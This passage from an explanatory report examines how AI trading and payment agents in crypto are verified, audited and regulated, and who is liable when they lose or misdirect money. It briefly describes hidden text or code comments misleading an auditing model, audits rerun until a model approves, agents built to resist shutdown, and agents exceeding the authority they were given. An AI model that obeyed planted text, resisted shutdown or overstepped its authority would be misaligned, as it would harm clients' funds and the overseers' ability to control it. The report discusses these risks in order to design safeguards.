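A faster method spot-checks a random path through the model's calculations and adds only milliseconds. It works well against a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but is not yet reliable against one that fabricates the entire calculation.

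A valid proof can also rest on bad data. An oracle can show that a price came from a particular website, but not that the price was correct.

### Auditing private code

A matching hash means little to a client who can't read the code, and developers of trading agents often want to keep their code secret. One solution is to have a language model inspect the code inside a TEE. Allen and colleagues describe a similar use for private documents, in which a model reads a company's tax returns and issues a credential, along with an attestation that identifies the model and the sources it used.

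For the trading agent, the auditing model could answer a published question, such as whether the code can send clients' money anywhere except a named exchange. The TEE would sign the answer together with the hash of the code. A client could check that the agent's own attestation contains the same hash, which would show that the agent is running the audited code. Any update to the code would change the hash and require a new audit.

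The signature proves only which model gave the verdict. The verdict could still be wrong, because models miss many flaws in smart contracts and a dishonest developer could try to mislead the auditor. Allen and colleagues give the example of a bank statement with hidden text that makes a model overestimate a loan applicant's savings. A comment in the code could mislead an auditing model in the same way. The developer could also repeat the audit until the model approved the code, then publish only that result. Recording every audit request publicly would make this easier to detect.

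Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, a companion proposal to ERC-8004, would have outside providers check an agent's code, website and wallet and issue zero-knowledge proofs of the results. Only the holder of the agent's wallet could see the details, so clients might have to rely on a risk score from 0 to 100 without knowing the reasons for it.

### An attested agent that loses the money

Suppose a client gives the trading agent $10,000. The agent runs in a TEE with an open model, and its published code makes whatever trade the model chooses, with leverage of up to five times. The model takes a $50,000 long position in ether, using the full leverage. Ether falls 12%, and the client loses $6,000.

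| Evidence | What it confirms | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| TEE attestation | The published code and model ran unaltered | Whether the model trades well |
| Oracle | The prices came from the named exchange | Where prices would go next |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model chose to buy | Whether buying was sensible |
| Audit inside a TEE | The auditing model found no way for the code to send the money elsewhere | How much the agent could lose on the exchange |
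| Past ratings | Earlier reviewers gave good scores | Whether those reviewers were genuine and the results will last |

Even if every check was accurate, the client would still have lost $6,000. A conventional trading bot could also pass these checks and lose money, but people could analyze its rules in advance. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can formally verify a rule-based bot against its specification, while current proof systems can't do this for a model with 13 billion parameters.

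The evidence still has some value. If the TEE worked properly, the developer didn't swap the model or override its decision, so the client can focus on whether the strategy was reasonable. Attestation can also make a simple safety rule credible. If the published code had banned leverage, the client could have confirmed the ban beforehand, and the same fall in ether would have cost $1,200.

### Protection from the agent's own operator

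A TEE also keeps the private key from the agent's operator, so the operator can't use it to steal clients' funds. The operator can't secretly read the agent's next trade either.

The same protection can prevent a useful intervention. In the example, the operator might have seen ether falling and wanted to close the position. Without a function for doing so, the operator could only turn off the machine, which would stop new trades but leave the position open. The client's remaining money might also be out of reach until the agent ran again.

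The developer can avoid this by building a way to intervene into the original code. For example, the code could let the client close all positions and withdraw at any time, and the attestation would show that it includes this function. The code could also let the operator pause trading, with the same risk of misuse as other kill switches. A developer who wants an agent to resist shutdown could leave out both functions, so clients should check for them before sending money.

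### Linking agents to people and companies

Many problems with ratings arise because one person can create any number of identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends binding each agent to the person it acts for, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same person. A registry could then count a thousand reviews from one person's agents as a single opinion. A developer who cheated clients would also find it harder to return under a new name.

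Xiong and colleagues similarly suggest grouping reviewers by verified identity or shared funding to limit each principal's influence on ratings. Gatta and colleagues point out that a lasting identity also allows punishments other than a bad rating, such as exclusion from a platform or legal action.

A verified developer can still offer a bad agent, and Ramji and colleagues note that identity credentials don't show how good a service is. Criminals may also use stolen identities or pay someone else to register. Verification makes repeated fraud harder but doesn't rule it out.

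The main objection is the loss of privacy, because linking a wallet to a named person on a public blockchain could reveal all of the wallet's past and future payments. If an agent buys medical information or legal advice, those payments could expose a great deal about its owner. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that identity checks conflict with the privacy norms of blockchain communities and that existing solutions are imperfect.

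With a zero-knowledge proof, a person could show a registry that they hold a valid identity and haven't already used it there, without giving their name. Allen and colleagues describe using documents from existing websites, such as bank statements, to prove identity, and enforcing limits on each user without revealing to the platform who they are. World, a blockchain-based identity project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, could also help distinguish people from AI systems.

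An anonymous credential can limit fake reviews, but a defrauded client can't use it to identify the developer. A third party could hold the developer's name and disclose it only after seeing evidence of fraud. Developers would have to trust the third party to keep their names private, and clients would have to trust it to disclose them when necessary.

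## Who is legally responsible for an agent's transactions

Knowing who owns an agent doesn't settle who is legally responsible for what it does. Suppose an American user tells an agent to buy some market data. One US company built the agent, a second supplies its language model and a third supplies its wallet. The agent finds a cheap seller and pays 5 USDC to an address that belongs to someone under US sanctions. Nobody at the three companies saw the payment, and the user never saw the address.

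The user faces the most legal risk of the four parties. The companies' liability depends mainly on how much control they had over the money and what they knew.

### The user's contract and the user's penalty

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US case law that judges often follow, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, so an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Electronic contract law is similar. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, lets "electronic agents" form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or what terms resulted. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person bound by the contract.

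Someone who gives an agent a wallet and tells it to shop has probably agreed to whatever it buys. A transaction is harder to attribute to anyone when a stranger ordered it. For example, the Grok-linked wallet apparently had no administrator, so it is hard to name anyone the transfer could have legally bound.

Sanctions law is stricter. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps a list of people and organizations that Americans may not deal with. *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case under the heading of strict liability. Mondaq's *OFAC Issues Sanctions Compliance Guidance for Virtual Currency Industry* explains that OFAC can impose a civil penalty on someone who neither knew about a violation nor intended one. The fact that an agent made the transaction is therefore no defense,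 although it may reduce the penalty.

The maximum civil penalty under the main sanctions statute was $377,700 per violation in 2025, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. OFAC's enforcement guidelines start much lower in ordinary cases. For one payment of 5 USDC, they give these starting points:

| | User reports it first | OFAC finds it first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary violation | $2.50 | $1,000 |
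| Egregious violation | $188,850 | $377,700 |

OFAC then adjusts the figure for factors such as cooperation and the quality of the person's precautions, and it often sends only a warning letter. The guidelines work badly for very small payments because the $1,000 applies to each transaction. If the agent bought 1,000 items at 5 cents each from the same seller, for a total of $50, the starting penalty would be $1 million. If the owner had reported the payments first, the starting penalty would be $25, but an owner who never looks at individual payments is unlikely to notice them in time.

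A refund would not solve the problem. Enzer and colleagues note that Americans must block and report any property they receive in which a sanctioned person has an interest. If the seller sent the 5 USDC back, the agent might spend it again within seconds, even though the law would require the user to hold it.

### The wallet company

A wallet company has to work out whether it broke sanctions itself and whether it is a money transmitter, a business that must register with the government, check its customers and report suspicious activity.

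OFAC's rules apply to wallet companies as well as banks. White & Case's *OFAC Sanctions Compliance Guidance for the Virtual Currency Industry* lists technology companies, wallet providers and users among those who have a part in preventing sanctions evasion. The closest precedent is OFAC's 2020 settlement with BitGo, a US company whose wallet service had processed 183 transactions for people in places such as Iran and Cuba. The transactions totaled $9,127.79, but the starting penalty was $183,000, and BitGo paid $98,830. BitGo had its customers' internet addresses, which showed their approximate locations, but had not used them for screening. A wallet company that could have compared a seller's wallet address with OFAC's published list but did not would be in a similar position.

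The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), another part of the Treasury, sets the rules on money transmission. FinCEN (2013) distinguished three roles in its guidance on virtual currencies. A user obtains virtual currency to buy goods or services and is not a money transmitter. An exchanger trades it for other money or currency as a business, and an administrator issues and redeems it. Exchangers and administrators are money transmitters if they accept and transmit virtual currency, or buy or sell it, unless an exemption applies. The guidance was still in force in June 2026, supplemented by later documents, according to CryptoSlate (2026).

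The person buying data in the example is a user, even though software makes the purchase. That would change if the agent accepted other people's cryptocurrency and sent it to third parties, because FinCEN's definition of money transmission covers accepting value from one person and transmitting it to another "by any means".

Under FinCEN's 2019 guidance, a wallet company that hosts its customers' funds and sends payments for them is a money transmitter, but one that only supplies software, so that customers keep their own keys, is not. When several parties are involved, FinCEN looks at who owns the money, where it is stored, whether the owner deals directly with the payment network, and whether the intermediary has "total independent control" over the value. A company that holds only a second key, which can approve a payment but can't make one alone, is not a money transmitter on that basis.

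Many agent wallets fall between these cases. If a smart contract enforces the spending limit and the owner keeps the main key, the wallet company has little control. If the company's servers hold the key and sign any transaction the owner's policy allows, the company's control depends on whether it could also sign without the owner. An x402 facilitator probably lacks the necessary control, because it can't redirect a payment.

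FinCEN's definition of a "person" covers individuals, companies, partnerships and "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". Software is not on the list, so the duties fall on whoever runs it. But in 2019 FinCEN also wrote that when a decentralized application transmits money, the rules may apply to the application, its owners or operators, or both, without explaining how a program with no owner would register.

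### The agent's builder and the model company

The builder's liability depends on whether it published software or runs a service. If the user downloaded the agent and runs it themselves, the builder took no part in the payment. If the agent runs on the builder's servers and chooses sellers from the builder's directory, OFAC has a better argument that the builder caused the violation. The sanctions statute forbids causing a violation as well as committing one. The model company is further removed because it supplied text that other software turned into a payment. Its position would be closer to the builder's if it also sold the finished agent.

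Private lawsuits are a more likely problem for both. Klungness and Rosenthal, in *The Rise (and Risks) of AI Agents in Crypto*, expect unhappy users to sue for negligence in running a service, or for product liability over faulty design and missing warnings. Exaggerating an agent's reliability could also break consumer-protection law. They suggest that companies limit their liability through their terms of service, so a user who has to pay a $1,000 penalty may be unable to recover it from anyone.

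Klungness and Rosenthal also point out that some model licenses forbid certain uses, such as financial advice. A builder that ignores such a term may have to answer to the model company as well as to its own customers.

### What the Tornado Cash cases decided

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a set of smart contracts that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The cases about it are the best guide to how US courts treat autonomous code, though none involved AI.

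OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had used it. Six users sued, and on November 26, 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in their favor in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The court held that OFAC had exceeded its authority, according to Levin, McDonald and colleagues in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. The statute lets OFAC block property, and the court decided that smart contracts nobody can change are not property. The court distinguished these from contracts that someone still controls and can alter, according to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on March 21, 2025.

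This would not help the user in the example, because a sanctioned person owns the address that received the money. The ruling matters more for contracts that an agent publishes and that nobody can alter. OFAC could still sanction the people behind such a contract and block their money, but under *Van Loon* it could not block the contract itself.

The criminal case against Roman Storm, one of the developers, concerns the developers' conduct rather than their code. Prosecutors said that he and his co-founders ran and promoted a service that processed over $1 billion in criminal proceeds, knew it was doing so, and made more than $12 million. The defense replied that no one could control the contracts and that users always kept their own funds. *U.S. v. Storm* (2026), published by the DeFi Education Fund, which lobbies for decentralized finance, reports that on August 6, 2025, the jury convicted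 Storm of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jury could not agree on the charges of conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions.

Storm has asked the judge to set the conviction aside, and prosecutors want to retry him on the other two charges. In August 2026 the judge moved the retrial to April 26, 2027, but had not yet ruled on Storm's request, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The case against another co-founder, Roman Semenov, was continuing in August 2025. That month, the law firm Willkie (2025) summarized press reports that a third developer, Alexey Pertsev, had been convicted of money laundering by a Dutch court and was appealing.

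Storm's conviction is only weak evidence of when agent builders might be liable until the judge rules. The jury applied a provision that covers sending money that the defendant knows comes from crime or that is meant to support crime. None of the three companies in the example knew anything about the seller. A builder that learned its agents were paying sanctioned sellers and kept running the service would be more like the defendant prosecutors described.

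Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said the department would not approve new charges under this provision against developers of truly decentralized software who don't control users' assets. A later administration could drop that policy. The policy also gives little protection to a company that runs agents on its own servers.

### The stablecoin issuer

The 5 USDC also involved its issuer, Circle, a company the user never chose. The GENIUS Act, which requires issuers to be able to freeze their coins when ordered to, takes effect on January 18, 2027. Rules from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, take effect the same day and cover reserves, redemption and custody. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the office left money laundering and sanctions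 to a separate rule.

FinCEN and OFAC's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), proposed in April, would require stablecoin issuers to monitor for suspicious transactions, run a sanctions program, and be able to block, freeze and reject payments that break the law.

How far these duties would reach depends on who deals directly with the issuer. According to the law firm Sidley, FinCEN separates transactions with the issuer from a "secondary market", in which the issuer takes part only through its smart contract. Only some of the duties would apply in the secondary market. One of FinCEN's examples of that market is a person paying a vendor from a self-hosted wallet, which is almost exactly what the agent did. Another law firm, Troutman, says a companion proposal in June on identifying customers would not cover people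 whose only contact is with the smart contract.

Circle would therefore have no duty to find out who owns the agent or who the seller is. It could freeze the seller's USDC only after somebody had identified the address.

### Why monitoring misses these payments

Banks and exchanges look for suspicious payments partly by size. A US money transmitter has to report suspicious activity that adds up to $2,000 or more, and to record details of transfers of $3,000 or more. Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* says the April proposal would make explicit that the record-keeping rule covers stablecoin transfers. At the average x402 payment of 26 cents, moving $3,000 would take more than 11,500 payments.

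Monitoring systems also count payments, and agents can set off these alarms too often. According to Hodge, their payments fall below nearly every value threshold and above nearly every count threshold. Suppose an agent buys a 5-cent price update every minute, and its exchange flags any customer who makes more than 100 payments a day. The agent would be flagged in under two hours, after spending about $5, but would take about four weeks to spend $2,000. An exchange with thousands of such customers would have to ignore the alarm or raise the limit, and either would make a bad payment easier to hide.

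Registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but Hodge notes that these declarations are voluntary, that nobody verifies them, and that most participants don't make them. Nobody reviews a payment between the agent's signature and the facilitator's submission either, so an employee has no chance to hold a doubtful one.

Hodge wants monitoring built for high transaction volumes. His employer, TRM Labs, sells monitoring, but he is right that thresholds designed for people don't suit agents. Sanctions screening is easier to automate. A wallet or facilitator could use software to check the recipient's address against OFAC's list almost instantly before every payment, whatever its size. This check would have stopped the payment in the example if OFAC had listed the address. It would miss a sanctioned seller using a newly created address, or an unlisted business in Iran.

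### The European Union and Singapore

European law would be more lenient toward the user. Regulation 269/2014, the EU's main regulation freezing Russian assets, excuses people who "did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect" that they were breaking it. The question would then be whether using an unsupervised agent was itself careless. A user who had turned on address screening would have a good argument that it was not, so precautions help a user's defense more directly under the European rule than under the American one.

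EU Regulation 2023/1113 requires crypto companies to send information about the payer and recipient with every transfer, however small. But the rule doesn't apply when no crypto company is involved, such as when an agent pays from its own wallet to a seller's own wallet.

Europe's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects without proof of negligence. The directive covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data but excludes purely financial loss, so it probably would not compensate an owner whose agent sent money to the wrong address. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

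Singapore has the most relevant court decision. Its Electronic Transactions Act, like the American laws, upholds contracts that automated systems make with each other without human review. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered what happens when such a contract contains an obvious mistake. A fault at the crypto exchange Quoine led a customer's trading program to sell ether for about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and the customer, B2C2, sued.

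Under Singapore law, a contract can be void if one side knew the other was mistaken. Programs don't know anything, so the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known or believed when writing the code. The programmer had set the extreme price as a fallback and was not trying to exploit anyone's error, so B2C2 won.

The majority relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. A language model's output can vary, and its developers don't choose its prices in advance. A court could look instead at what the owner knew when giving the agent its instructions, but it would learn little from an instruction such as "make money". The decision therefore leaves open how courts should assess knowledge when an AI agent makes the trade.

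### What regulators have said about agents

Regulators have started to address agents directly, mostly through warnings and reviews. In December 2025 FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or reason in ways that are hard to trace afterward. In January 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of AI's long-term effects on consumer finance, including those of more autonomous systems. The same month, Singapore's technology regulator published a voluntary framework under which organizations that deploy AI agents remain accountable for them.

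These statements call for companies to supervise agents but don't specify who pays for the losses when supervision fails. Regulators can also revoke a brokerage firm's license, but a person running an agent from a laptop has no license to revoke.

### Who should pay

Holding the person who deploys an agent liable is closest to existing law. That person chooses the task, the budget and the wallet, and can easily cap spending. But a deployer may be unable to foresee the failure. Nik Pash, who worked at OpenAI, didn't anticipate what his agent Lobstar Wilde would do after a crash. Deployers may also have too little money to compensate anyone.

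Developers know more about their models and usually have more money. The draft SAFE AI Act, which was not law as of December 4, 2026, would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

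The draft's effect on crypto losses would depend on the words "unintended" and "third parties". If an agent drained a stranger's wallet on its own initiative, the stranger could presumably sue the model's developer. The user who paid the sanctioned seller is not a third party and might get nothing. Developer liability also wouldn't suit the theft from AIXBT, which was probably a break-in. Developers can't see or correct what people do with an open model they have downloaded. Strict liability might lead US companies to stop releasing such models, while agents keep using Chinese ones whose developers are hard to sue.

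Wallet companies are in the best position to stop a payment, because they can check it before signing. Holding them liable would give them a reason to screen addresses and set sensible default limits. But FinCEN's test gives them a reason to have as little control as possible, since control can make them money transmitters. Under both rules, a company might offer only software it cannot supervise, and users who disliked the checks could switch to a free plugin with none. Lawmakers could avoid this by specifying that screening payments does not by itself make a company a money transmitter.

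Compulsory insurance could compensate victims even if an agent's owner was poor, and insurers could charge less for agents with tight limits. But insurers need to estimate losses, and only a few cases of agents losing large sums are public, with disputed causes. Insurers could also face thousands of claims in the same week if 10,000 insured agents use the same model and someone finds a message that fools it. A low cap on each policy would make that risk manageable but leave victims of large thefts with little compensation.

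Legal personality would make the agent itself responsible, able to own property, sign contracts and be sued, as a company can. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU consider such a status for the most sophisticated robots, and many experts objected. Prison and poverty don't deter an agent, and its owner could give it $100 and let it take risks worth millions. A required deposit would help, but it would have to be large enough to cover the harm, which would make it much like insurance. Personality would at least fill one gap by allowing an agent to become a money transmitter without any change to FinCEN's regulation, which already defines a person to include any entity that the law recognizes.

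Combining the proposals would fit the evidence better than adopting any one of them. Wallet companies could be liable for failing to make simple checks, such as comparing addresses with a sanctions list, and deployers for harm an agent causes while acting within the authority they gave it. Developers could be liable when neither the model's instructions nor an attacker explains its harmful action. Courts would still have to decide which of these happened, and the dispute over the AIXBT theft shows that this can be hard even when the team behind the agent cooperates.

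### When no operator can be found

All of these proposals except legal personality assume there is a person or company to hold responsible. If an agent pays its own bills and nobody admits to releasing it, investigators can look for whoever funded its first wallet or received its profits. If that fails, they have to act against its money and suppliers.

When US prosecutors can't find the owner of property, they can sue the property itself in a civil forfeiture case. A judge can award them an agent's stablecoins this way, and the issuer can freeze the coins and hand over their value. Once authorities know which companies an agent uses, they can also order its hosting company to switch it off or its model provider to cut off its access.

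The nearest precedent is the US government's case against Ooki DAO, a crypto trading project that claimed to have no one in charge. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission delivered the lawsuit through the project's online help chat and its forum. Nobody defended the case, and in 2023 the judge imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the project's website to shut down. The judge could treat Ooki DAO as an association because people held tokens that let them vote on its affairs, but an agent that nobody controls has no such members.

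Forfeiture may also be impossible to enforce. If the agent holds its funds in ether and the only copy of the key is inside a trusted execution environment, a court can award the money to victims, but there is nobody it can order to pay. Switching off the machine would stop the agent, but might also make the ether permanently inaccessible.
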